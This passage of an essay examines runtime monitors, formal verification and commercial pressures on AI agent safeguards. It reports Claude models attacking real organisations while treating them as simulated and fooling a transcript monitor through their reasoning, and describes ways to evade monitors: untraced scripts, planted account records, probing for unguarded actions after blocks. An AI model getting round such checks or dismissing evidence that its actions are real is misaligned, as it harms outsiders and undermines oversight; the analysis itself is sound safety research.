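- reading f changes T to T ⊔ σ(f), because the agent might now repeat what it read;
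- the agent may upload f to an outside site only if T ⊔ σ(f) is Public.

In the inventory example, the copy gives the report the Sensitive label, so the monitor blocks the second upload. If the agent first moves the inventory through ten temporary files, each of them gets the label too. One rule therefore covers chains of any length, whereas nobody could list every forbidden sequence of commands.

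The full policy has 24 rules. Sistla and colleagues proved in Lean that it guarantees seven properties for every permitted sequence of abstract actions. One is that Secret data never reaches a machine outside the local network. The proof doesn't cover the translation from system calls to abstract actions. If Tether misses one way of copying a file, the copy won't carry the label and Tether will allow the upload. Proofs about a BDI agent's beliefs have the same limitation, because they also depend on correct input. To look for such gaps, Sistla and colleagues had another AI agent attack the system. Its success rate was 40% at first and fell to zero after they repaired the faults it exposed.

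### Tether's results and their limits

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two coding-agent benchmarks in which some agents had a harmful side task. They compared Tether with Claude Code's auto mode, in which a language model (here Claude Sonnet 5) reviews each action.

| Monitor | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 (100%) | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
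| Auto mode, default rules | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
| Auto mode, given Tether's policy | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

Auto mode missed attacks inside scripts, whose behaviour the command line doesn't show. When given Tether's policy to read, it raised fewer false alarms than Tether but let more attacks through.

The perfect score applies only to runs in which Tether could trace every action. Sistla and colleagues report that 28.2% of runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other need a person or a model to judge the content. For example, an agent can write malicious code into a file it is allowed to edit without breaking any rule about where data may go. Many other runs used databases or background processes, which Tether can block but can't yet trace. The developers also refined the policy over several rounds against benchmark runs, with a language model's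 help, so a company with different tasks should expect worse results.

Of the 74 false alarms, 17 came from how Tether handles folder searches. A search opens every file in the folder, including secret ones. Tether detects only that the files were opened, so it treats them as read by the agent and restricts what the agent does next. Another 50 came from changes to protected files that weren't part of the task, and a company might well want to know about those.

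A false-alarm rate of 4.7% is also a bigger problem when real attacks are rare, as they are here. Suppose one run in 1,000 is an attack. In 100,000 runs, Tether would block all 100 attacks and about 4,700 harmless runs, so about 98% of the blocked runs would be harmless. Staff who review the blocked runs could easily get used to approving them.

### Harm from a series of ordinary steps

Labels work well against leaks because the harm travels with the data. For other actions, the danger depends on whether somebody approved them, or how long ago. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested how well a formal monitor catches these cases by running it over recorded agent runs. Their basic rule requires an earlier approval for any risky action. For actions that destroy something, it reads:

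□ ∀a (destructive(a) → ⧫ approved(a))

Here ∀a means "for every a" and ⧫ means "at some earlier time". Four more rules of the same form cover switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out and operating a device.

STAC, one set of recordings, contains 483 attacks built from steps that each look ordinary. The monitor flagged the final, harmful step in 347 of them (71.8%). In AgentDojo, the prompt-injection test, it flagged 70.1% of the 1,931 attacks that had succeeded against GPT-4o. But it also flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%), including 79.2% of those on banking tasks. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the rules could help pick out runs for human review but should not block actions automatically.

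We can learn little from these figures about how well temporal logic handles sequences, because the recordings lack the history that the rules refer to. No AgentDojo run contains an approval, because the user sends only one message, at the start. Only six of the STAC attacks include any approval. Without approvals to find, the monitor flagged every transfer and every deletion, as a list of keywords would have done. Approvals are common where the user stays in the conversation. In 52.5% of 1,980 recorded τ-bench conversations, the user gave permission before the agent changed anything. The attack recordings also lack real times, so they can't be used to test a rule such as "consent must be less than 24 hours old".

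Checking past transactions reduced false alarms where the recordings included them. Kekatos and colleagues describe two banking runs with the same three steps: read the inbox, look up past transactions, send money. In the legitimate run, the money goes to a supplier listed in those transactions, while in the other it goes to an account number found only in an attacker's email. A rule that flags transfers only when they go to unknown accounts cut the false-alarm rate on the banking tasks from 44.0% to 24.0%, but detection also fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. The false-alarm rates come from just 25 harmless runs, but across 700 harmless runs with many models, the rule removed 75 false alarms and added none.

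An attacker may be able to falsify this history, because some of it comes from messages that outsiders write. When the researchers planted text that looked like an account record, the rule accepted the attacker's account in 94% of the banking runs it had previously flagged. They then changed the rule to accept only account details returned by a lookup the agent itself had made. This stopped the planted text from working and left detection and false alarms unchanged. An attacker who controls the system that answers the lookup could still succeed. On recordings without planted text, the original and repaired rules gave identical results, so a company that tested only on normal business would have missed the weakness.

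The monitor did poorly on a third set of recordings, R-Judge, flagging 23.6% of unsafe runs and 16.3% of safe ones. Most of the harm in R-Judge is in what the agent writes, such as private information or unsafe advice. More complete records would not help much in these cases, because the type and order of the agent's actions look normal.

### Ten gaps in a list of 1,000

Suppose an agent with a shell can take 1,000 kinds of irreversible action, and engineers have written correct rules for 99% of them. If the agent takes *n* irreversible actions, chosen at random, the chance that at least one has no correct rule is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is 63% after 100 actions and 95% after 300.

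An agent that tries a different kind of action after each block will reach a gap sooner. If it never repeats a kind, it needs on average (1,000 + 1) ÷ (10 + 1) = 91 attempts. Raising coverage to 99.9% leaves one gap and raises the average to about 500 attempts, which software might make in a day. Real agents don't choose at random, and an unguarded action isn't always harmful. But an attacker who knows the rules needs only one attempt, so 99% coverage may give almost no protection against them.

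The list also goes out of date. In a 2021 talk called *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher pointed out that certification often assumes engineers can identify a finite set of hazards beforehand, and that this set won't change during the system's life. This is reasonable in a predictable environment, where engineers can write the responses in advance. Auto GCAS, for example, has only one hazard, the ground. But an agent with a shell may face new hazards whenever somebody installs a program or connects another service.

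Fisher concluded that engineers should verify how and why a system makes its decisions. He complained that it was "far too popular" to let an autonomous system act freely and have a monitor flag anything bad. His complaint applies directly to the envelope view, even though that view relies on his methods. His own approach has a related weakness, since a BDI agent can't consider a hazard that its programmers never thought of. But its fixed plan library is an advantage here, because the agent can't invent another action when one is blocked.

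### Dickson's critique and the replies

Listing hazards is harder still when the proof is supposed to cover physical or social outcomes, as in Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal for guaranteed safe AI. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that such proofs will apply only to rough models of the world. He gives the example of the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. Its engineers used formal tools to check the design for internal errors, but nobody proved that the landing would succeed. By one analysis he cites, software causes about a fifth of the failure risk on Mars missions.

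Dickson's hardest case is a machine that makes DNA to order and comes with a proof that it will never make anything harmful. He argues that predicting precisely how a new virus affects people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Misinformation is no easier to specify. A genuine photograph can mislead people when it is shown out of context, so a rule that checks only the photograph can't determine whether it is safe to send.

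Martinez Suñe replied that the proposal doesn't depend on a failure rate of zero, because a specification can set a limit on the probability of harm. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a longer answer by Ammann, now at ARIA, argues that a model can be imprecise as long as its errors are on the safe side. For example, one can show that a virus can't infect people by checking that none of its proteins could get it into a human cell, without simulating a body. Ammann acknowledges that this test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

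Her argument is sound, but only if the list of routes to harm is complete. Dickson had already mentioned that somebody could insert the DNA directly into a human cell, which a check on how viruses enter cells wouldn't catch. A cautious model still needs a list of hazards. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, doubts that biologists know enough to build one, and says the proposal would require something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

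The two sides disagree less about software. Dickson expects formal methods to remain useful for finding faults in code. Ammann concedes that natural language is too open for anyone to specify safe conversation, and suggests power grids and supply chains as better uses. The payments agent's tasks involve both software and natural language. A program can check "Never pay without approval" by looking up an entry in a database, but "Never mislead a supplier" depends on what the supplier will believe after reading an email, and neither side offers a way to prove that.

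### Models told that the internet was a simulation

A specification can also fail because the engineers are wrong about the environment the agent is running in. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had entered three real organisations' systems during security exercises. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the models were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that built the exercises. Anthropic's September assessment added a fourth incident and examined the first three in detail.

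If engineers had put a formal layer around these exercises and modelled only the simulated machines, a prover could have shown that no sequence of actions would harm an outsider, because the model contained no outsiders. The proof would have been valid but would have given no assurance that real outsiders were safe.

The engineers would also have had trouble finding a rule to enforce, since none of the instructions stated which systems the models were allowed to attack. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise, partly because it had the same name as the fictional target. When Anthropic re-ran parts of the exercise with added signs that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A list of permitted addresses, enforced outside the model, would have protected the company whatever the model believed. Anthropic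 thinks the incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as planned.

The false assumption doesn't fully explain the models' behaviour. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September, it had concluded that the models tended to dismiss or misread strong evidence that the systems were real. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated, and in re-runs it stopped only when the evidence that they were real was unambiguous.

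Anthropic also checked whether its learned monitors would have caught the three incidents. Auto mode would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of an internal research model's. A separate monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions when it couldn't read the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could, because it judged from the reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Newer monitors, which Anthropic built to stop models from leaving their test environments, caught the behaviour reliably, but their developers already knew what kind of failure to look for.

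### What each remedy gives up

One response to an incomplete list is to deny by default, so that the agent may do only what somebody has explicitly permitted. This blocks the ten unguarded actions, but it also blocks any harmless action the engineers forget to permit. If the agent can also take 9,000 kinds of harmless action and the engineers permit 99% of those, 90 remain blocked. That is a good tradeoff for payments but a poor one for a research assistant that needs to visit websites the engineers have never heard of. Default denial also has to apply to effects, as Tether's list of permitted network addresses does, because an agent with permission to run any Python script can do almost anything unless something checks what the script does.

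Engineers can also replace the shell with a few commands, such as "pay" and "look up an order". The agent then has only a few ways to take a dangerous action, but it can't do any job for which nobody has built a command, which brings back the problem of writing enough plans. Sistla and colleagues ran into this limit when they looked for other formal tools to compare with Tether. One combination used a restricted shell that couldn't run ordinary Linux programs or general Python scripts, so it couldn't attempt the coding tasks.

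Adding learned judgement preserves the most generality, because a model can assess an action nobody foresaw, but it gives up the guarantee. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, try to keep part of the guarantee by having the model answer only fixed questions, such as whether an account number came from an untrusted message. A conventional program combines the answers with other recorded facts and applies the rules. Because each question has a limited set of answers, a solver can check before deployment whether any combination would lead the rules to allow something forbidden. *ActGov* reports fewer successful prompt injections with little loss of task success. But if the model answers a question wrongly, the program can permit a harmful action without breaking any rule, and the questions don't cover dangers that nobody foresaw.

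Three requests to an office agent show how the remedies differ:

| Request | Deny by default | Narrow tools | Learned judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay an approved invoice | allowed, if somebody listed it | allowed | probably allowed |
| Run a new script that compares two sets of accounts | blocked | impossible | probably allowed |
| Send a supplier a misleading email | allowed, if the agent may send email | allowed, if there is an email command | may be blocked |

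A company can use different remedies for different actions. It could give the agent a shell on a machine that has no bank password and no connection to the bank, and send all payments through a single command that rejects any payment without an approval. The list of actions that move money would then have one entry, whatever the agent did in the shell. The shell would still need something like Tether to protect the company's files, and only a person or another model could judge the emails.

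## Commercial pressure to loosen the layer, and pressure to keep it

A company that sends every payment through one checked command can also remove the check. The check slows people down every day, while the accidents it prevents may be years apart. Whether a decision layer stays in use therefore depends partly on who is harmed by the delays and who is harmed by the accidents.

### When an operator keeps a check

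Let *p* be the amount by which a check reduces the chance of an accident each time the agent acts, and *L* the loss an accident causes. Let *s* be the share of that loss that falls on the operator, the company running the agent. Finally, let *c* be the friction, meaning the average cost of the check per action in delay, staff time and harmless actions blocked. The operator gains by keeping the check if

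*p* × *L* × *s* > *c*

Society as a whole bears the entire loss, so for society the check is worth keeping if *p* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose a check on payments cuts the risk of an accident by 1 in 100,000 per payment, and an accident costs $1 million. The check is then worth $10 per payment. If the company bears only 30% of the loss and its customers and suppliers bear the rest, the check is worth $3 to the company. If the check also adds $5 of friction per payment, the company would drop it, even though its total benefit exceeds its cost. The company would keep the check if the friction fell below $3 or its share of the loss rose above 50%.

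Branwen argues that competition removes people from the loop. This argument is about *c*, most of which comes from waiting for a person and from false alarms.

The model assumes that the company knows *p*, which is hard to learn from experience. If the company makes 10,000 payments a year, the check prevents one accident per decade on average. A manager who removes it has a 74% chance of going three years without an accident, and will have saved $150,000 in friction by then. If none happens, colleagues will see that as good evidence that the company never needed the check.

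The person who decides may also be an employee who bears almost none of the loss. An engineer loses time waiting for an approval, but the employer pays if skipping it leads to an accident.

### Approving 97% of the prompts

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users for permission before it ran most commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these prompts. About 62% of users had at some point bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and the rule was often broad enough to allow nearly any command. The share of users with a standing rule was growing by about one percentage point a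 week.

Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore paid for an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, who worked on a coding task without knowing what the study was measuring. Partway through, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode, the learned classifier that Sistla and colleagues compared with Tether, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed six that testers had refused.

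The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were not working on their own projects and had nothing at risk, so owners of real code might be more careful. But the testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early on, which suggests that fatigue was only part of the problem.

In the payments example, a perfect check was worth $10 per action. A check that catches 13.6% of accidents is worth $1.36, so if its friction costs $5 per action, even society would be better off without it. A check that catches 89% is worth $8.90 to society and $2.67 to a company that bears 30% of the loss. People who switch off a weak, annoying check may therefore be acting sensibly, but they risk having nothing in its place.

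People rejected 39% of the whole plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Some of the plan rejections were probably about taste or efficiency, not safety. Still, the gap is encouraging for authored layers, where people read a set of rules once instead of judging hundreds of separate actions.

This evidence doesn't measure how often people disable a verified layer. The prompts were requests to a person, and the standing rules were shortcuts that users wrote. A filter that stops only unapproved payments would interrupt people far less. But people could easily come to bypass a badly written filter, as they did the prompts. A busy office would soon have disabled the baggage gate that wrongly blocked an airline agent 40 times out of 42.

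### A learned check becomes the default

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In late October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. It also stopped charging Claude Code users on those plans for the compute the classifier uses, which removed another small deterrent to using auto mode.

The classifier shows how reducing friction can weaken a check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a quick filter that leans towards blocking, followed by a slower review of whatever the filter flags. The filter alone blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the review cut the needless blocks to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%.

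Suppose an agent takes 10,000 ordinary actions and ten dangerous ones. The second stage prevents 810 needless blocks but lets about one more dangerous action through. That is worthwhile if an average dangerous action does less harm than 810 interruptions, but not if it deletes a company's customer database. The miss rates come from only 52 real cases, so the actual number of extra dangerous actions let through could be noticeably higher or lower.

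Anthropic also graded real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. This agrees with the experiment, but users chose their own mode, a model did the grading, and the comparison excludes sessions that weren't flagged.

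Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result because its product is more useful when it can work for hours unattended. It reports that auto mode users on its team and enterprise plans ship about 25% more code changes than other users. Keen users may have adopted the mode first, so the figure probably overstates the gain, but a company that expected even half that gain would have a strong reason to drop manual approval.

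Garner Health, an Anthropic customer, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees and no longer depends on hand-written lists of permitted commands. A learned classifier replaced the lists, partly because of the work of maintaining them. The product still supports hand-written limits. Companies can add categories that the classifier should never approve, whatever a user asks for, and administrators, who answer for the company's losses as well as its delays, can set the default mode for everyone.

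Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems, although its own experiment shows how weak that safeguard can be. A company that follows the advice would do well to keep such reviews rare and occasionally test its reviewers with planted mistakes.

### The emergency braking on Uber's test car

The best-documented case of a company weakening its own safety layers is that of Uber's self-driving division, whose test car killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

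The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact.

Uber had programmed the car to wait one second if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or a very abrupt change in braking. During that second, the software checked the hazard and the human operator had time to take over. If full permitted braking could still prevent the crash after the delay, the car braked. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually. Uber told investigators it added the delay because it was worried that false alarms would cause needless extreme manoeuvres. In Tempe, the delay ended 0.2 seconds before the impact, and the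 car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The car, a Volvo, also had a factory-fitted system that could brake for pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Soon after the crash, Fortune (2018) reported that Uber had told the NTSB this would "reduce the potential for erratic behavior". According to the final investigation, this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize between conflicting commands.

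Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a standard car of the same model, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed sharply before hitting it.

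Both decisions fit the friction model. A car that brakes hard for imaginary obstacles is unpleasant and sometimes dangerous, and making two braking systems work together takes engineering time. Uber overcame both problems once the crash gave it a strong enough reason. It changed its radars' frequencies, agreed with Volvo on which system should have priority, and had the factory system running again when testing resumed nine months later. It also removed the one-second delay and reported no increase in false alarms, although its cars were by then limited to 25 mph instead of 45.

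### How safeguards make one another look unnecessary

Uber had also stopped using two operators in each test car, one to watch the road and one to take notes. In autumn 2017, it gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which allowed it to run more cars. The operator in Tempe was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent about a third of the driving time looking down, and looked up about a second before the impact.

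The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision among the contributing factors. It also pointed out that people are very bad at watching for failures in an automatic system, and get worse as the system becomes more reliable. A company that relies on a person to catch these failures therefore has a weaker backup than it thinks.

Each decision like these can look reasonable on its own. Suppose a car has three independent safeguards, and each misses one hazard in ten. Together they miss one in 1,000. Removing any one of them raises the miss rate to one in 100, an increase of 0.9 percentage points. If two teams each remove a different safeguard, assuming the other two are still in place, they will expect to add 1.8 points in total, but the miss rate will rise to one in ten, an increase of 9.9 points.

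The same reasoning applies to a payments filter. Engineers may loosen it because a manager reviews large payments, while the manager may approve every payment because the filter has already checked it. A proof about the filter can't prevent this, but a proof that states its assumptions at least gives engineers a written list of what they must not remove elsewhere.

After the crash, Uber suspended road tests in every city, closed its Tempe operation in May 2018, and restarted that December on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. A company that expects losses like these bears a large share of *L*, even if it pays little compensation. This is one reason Waymo, whose robotaxis have no backup driver, might keep a separate validation layer while the rest of its software relies more on learning.

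### Salesforce's return to scripted steps

Customers can also push a company towards authored layers. Salesforce, which makes sales and customer service software, sells Agentforce, a platform businesses use to build their own agents. In the original version, a language model made every decision as it went. In October 2025, Salesforce introduced Agent Script, a language that combines fixed workflows with a model's reasoning, and the new version became generally available in February 2026.

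That December, The Information reported that Salesforce executives were telling customers that Agentforce sometimes works better when it relies less on language models. The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models* quotes one of them, Sanjna Parulekar: "We all had more confidence in LLMs a year ago." A spokesperson denied that the company was backtracking. Madhav Thattai, chief operating officer of Salesforce's AI business, told Morgan in *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?* that the company wanted to control how agents carry out a process, and that 90% consistency was unacceptable in finance or healthcare.

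The complaint is easy to understand for work with several steps. Salesforce's chief executive had said its agents were about 93% accurate. At that rate per step, an agent would get five steps in a row right only about 70% of the time. dri.es' *The Control Layers of AI* describes a version of this problem at Vivint, a security company that used Agentforce to send satisfaction surveys after service calls. For weeks, nobody noticed that some surveys weren't going out. The agents were skipping steps, and Salesforce responded by adding more fixed workflow.

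Salesforce explains the new design with a bank transfer. Developers write some instructions as code and others as prompts for the model. Before a transfer, the code checks that the customer has supplied both accounts and an amount, that the amount is within a limit, and that the balance covers it. A yes/no variable called "validation_passed" starts as false and becomes true only when all the checks succeed. Until then, the transfer command is not among the model's available tools, so the model cannot call it, whatever the customer says. Salesforce advises developers never to let the model set such a variable.

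The variable does the same job as the context of a BDI plan, and the platform enforces it as a runtime monitor would. Salesforce compiles each script into a graph of states, which suits model checking, but describes no proof that a script meets a specification. In Salesforce's own example, the script fetches the balance only once to avoid repeated requests. If another payment leaves the account while the customer is answering a question, the transfer command could become available based on an outdated balance. The payments agent had the same fault when somebody withdrew an approval halfway through a plan. The bank's other systems would probably reject the transfer, but a model checker could find the error before a customer encountered it.

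Scripts also reduced the number of language model calls at run time. In the old version, even a simple exchange needed at least three calls and a task with several steps needed five or more, whereas a fixed step needs none. In the friction model, *c* is therefore negative when a company saves more on model calls than it spends on writing and maintaining the script. Such a company will keep the script even if it bears none of the loss from an accident. These savings give companies a much stronger commercial reason to keep authored steps than a safety argument alone.

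Salesforce offers some evidence that scripts benefit customers. Datasite, whose software supports company mergers, used them to guide its customer-service agent. Salesforce reports that the share of cases the agent handled without passing them to a person rose from the low 60s to an average of 82%. This is a vendor's success story about one customer, and other improvements may have contributed.

*What the “Salesforce Capitulated on LLMs” crowd reveals about the chatbot fallacy*, a post on a trade blog, argues that the scripts were never a retreat. It quotes Muralidhar Krishnaprasad, a Salesforce technology executive, who compares them to database triggers, fixed operations that run before or after a change to the data. The post also accepts that customers were right to question reliability if vendors had sold them autonomy without guardrails. Salesforce kept using language models but moved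 many decisions from the model back into code because customers needed the same steps to happen every time.

### Plans to loosen the script again

Salesforce's *The “Intern” in the Machine* compares today's agents to interns, who start with a script and get more freedom as they prove reliable. Salesforce expects that it will eventually need fewer scripts and that they will become more flexible. This is close to Chung's advice to add structure while models need it and remove it later.

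The same article describes a rule that Salesforce had to abandon. Its customer-service agent had started recommending competitors' software, so the company told it never to mention another company's product. The agent then became useless to customers who wanted to connect Salesforce to software they already owned. Salesforce replaced the rule with an instruction to act in the customer's best interest while remembering that it represents Salesforce. A model can follow that instruction sensibly, but nobody could use a prover to check that it does.

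The example suggests which rules are likely to survive. The ban on naming competitors was meant to capture a judgement about helpful conversation, and it blocked many useful answers, whereas a rule that a transfer must not exceed the balance blocks almost nothing users want. Salesforce similarly calls unpredictability acceptable when little is at stake but "a liability" in core business operations.

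Salesforce's newer products reflect both pressures. The company has publicly predicted that businesses will soon give agents goals instead of instructions. *Salesforce agents gain a runtime that pursues goals over weeks, not chats* (Rijo, 2026) describes seven ready-made agents that Salesforce announced in September 2026. One of them, Hunter, pursues sales over weeks or months and chooses its own tasks. Salesforce planned to release it generally in November, after a pilot. Another, Marshall, runs back-office processes, and Salesforce promotes its fixed execution and its record of every action. In the announcement, Salesforce did not explain how customers set the limits within which Hunter may act without asking a salesperson.

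The market has not settled on one design. Giving an agent more freedom is attractive for sales emails, where a bad one costs little and a successful one brings in revenue. It is riskier in back-office processes, where a skipped step can lose a company money or make it fail an audit.

### What liability and insurance can change

Liability law can increase the share of the loss that a company bears. In the payments example, the company keeps the check only if its share is above 50%. Courts could raise that share by making companies pay for more of the harm their agents cause to others. They could also treat a disabled safeguard as evidence of carelessness, which would raise the share for companies that disable their checks.

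Insurance can weaken or preserve the company's incentive to keep the check. If the company's policy covers everything above the first $100,000 of any loss it is liable for, the check is worth only $1 per payment to the company, because the insurer bears the rest of the risk. If the insurer lowers the premium by the full amount the check saves the insurer, the company again gets the full benefit of avoiding its own liability.

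| Company's legal share of a $1 million loss | Value of the check without insurance | Insured, same premium with or without the check | Insured, premium reflects the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $3 | $1 | $3 |
| 100% | $10 | $1 | $10 |

Because the friction costs $5, the company keeps the check only if it is fully liable and either has no insurance or pays a premium that is lower with the check in place. Insurance that covers only a company's liability therefore can't make up for weak liability law, and a fixed premium can remove the incentive that strong law creates.

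A small company can't pay out more than it owns, so the check is worth at most $2 to one with $200,000 in assets and no insurance, however strict the law is. Requiring insurance would help, provided the premium were lower for companies that use the check.

An insurer can offer such a discount only if it knows that the check was running. An authored layer has an advantage here because it can record which rule allowed each action. Salesforce writes in its account of the bank transfer that "the agent decided" is not a defensible answer in a compliance review. But the same records would help an injured customer show that a company had switched a rule off, so the company also has a reason not to keep them.

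After the Tempe crash, the NTSB concluded that disabling Volvo's system without fully replacing it had increased the risk. But the NTSB does not assign legal liability, and the federal statute it cites bars anyone from using its accident reports as evidence in a civil action for damages. Anyone suing over a disabled safety layer would need other evidence that disabling it increased the risk.

### Rules for test cars in Arizona

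Law can also require a layer directly. The rules that applied to Uber's car did so only weakly. In 2015, Arizona's governor allowed companies to test automated vehicles as long as somebody, inside or outside the car, could direct its movement if necessary. Companies didn't have to apply for permission or describe their safeguards.

A second order, issued 17 days before the crash, came closer to requiring a safety layer. A company testing cars with nobody inside had to state in writing that the cars could reach a "minimal risk condition" after a failure, for example by coming to a complete stop. The backup controller in a Simplex system does roughly the same thing. But the state had no process for checking these statements, and Uber did not have to submit one because its car had an operator in it.

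Federal rules left a similar gap. When the NTSB adopted its findings in November 2019, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets US vehicle safety standards, had no standard for automatic emergency braking or automated driving. Uber said every system the federal standards required had stayed on. NHTSA invited developers to submit safety self-assessments but did not require or approve them.

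Eight days after the crash, Arizona's governor told the state's transport department to suspend Uber's tests. A state's power to stop a company's operations gives the company a strong reason to avoid accidents, but Arizona used that power only after a death. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require an application with a plan for managing crash risk and inattentive operators, and have experts evaluate the application before any testing. In November 2019, Arizona had still not created such a process. The NTSB also asked NHTSA to make the safety assessments mandatory and to review them.

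The effect of a legal requirement depends on its wording. Suppose a law required human approval for every large payment an agent makes. A company could comply by employing somebody who glances at each request and approves 97% of them, and Anthropic's experiment suggests that this person would miss most of the dangerous ones. A law that required the check to catch a stated share of planted test cases would be harder to satisfy with a formality. It would also let the company use a person, a learned classifier or a verified rule, whichever passes at the lowest cost.
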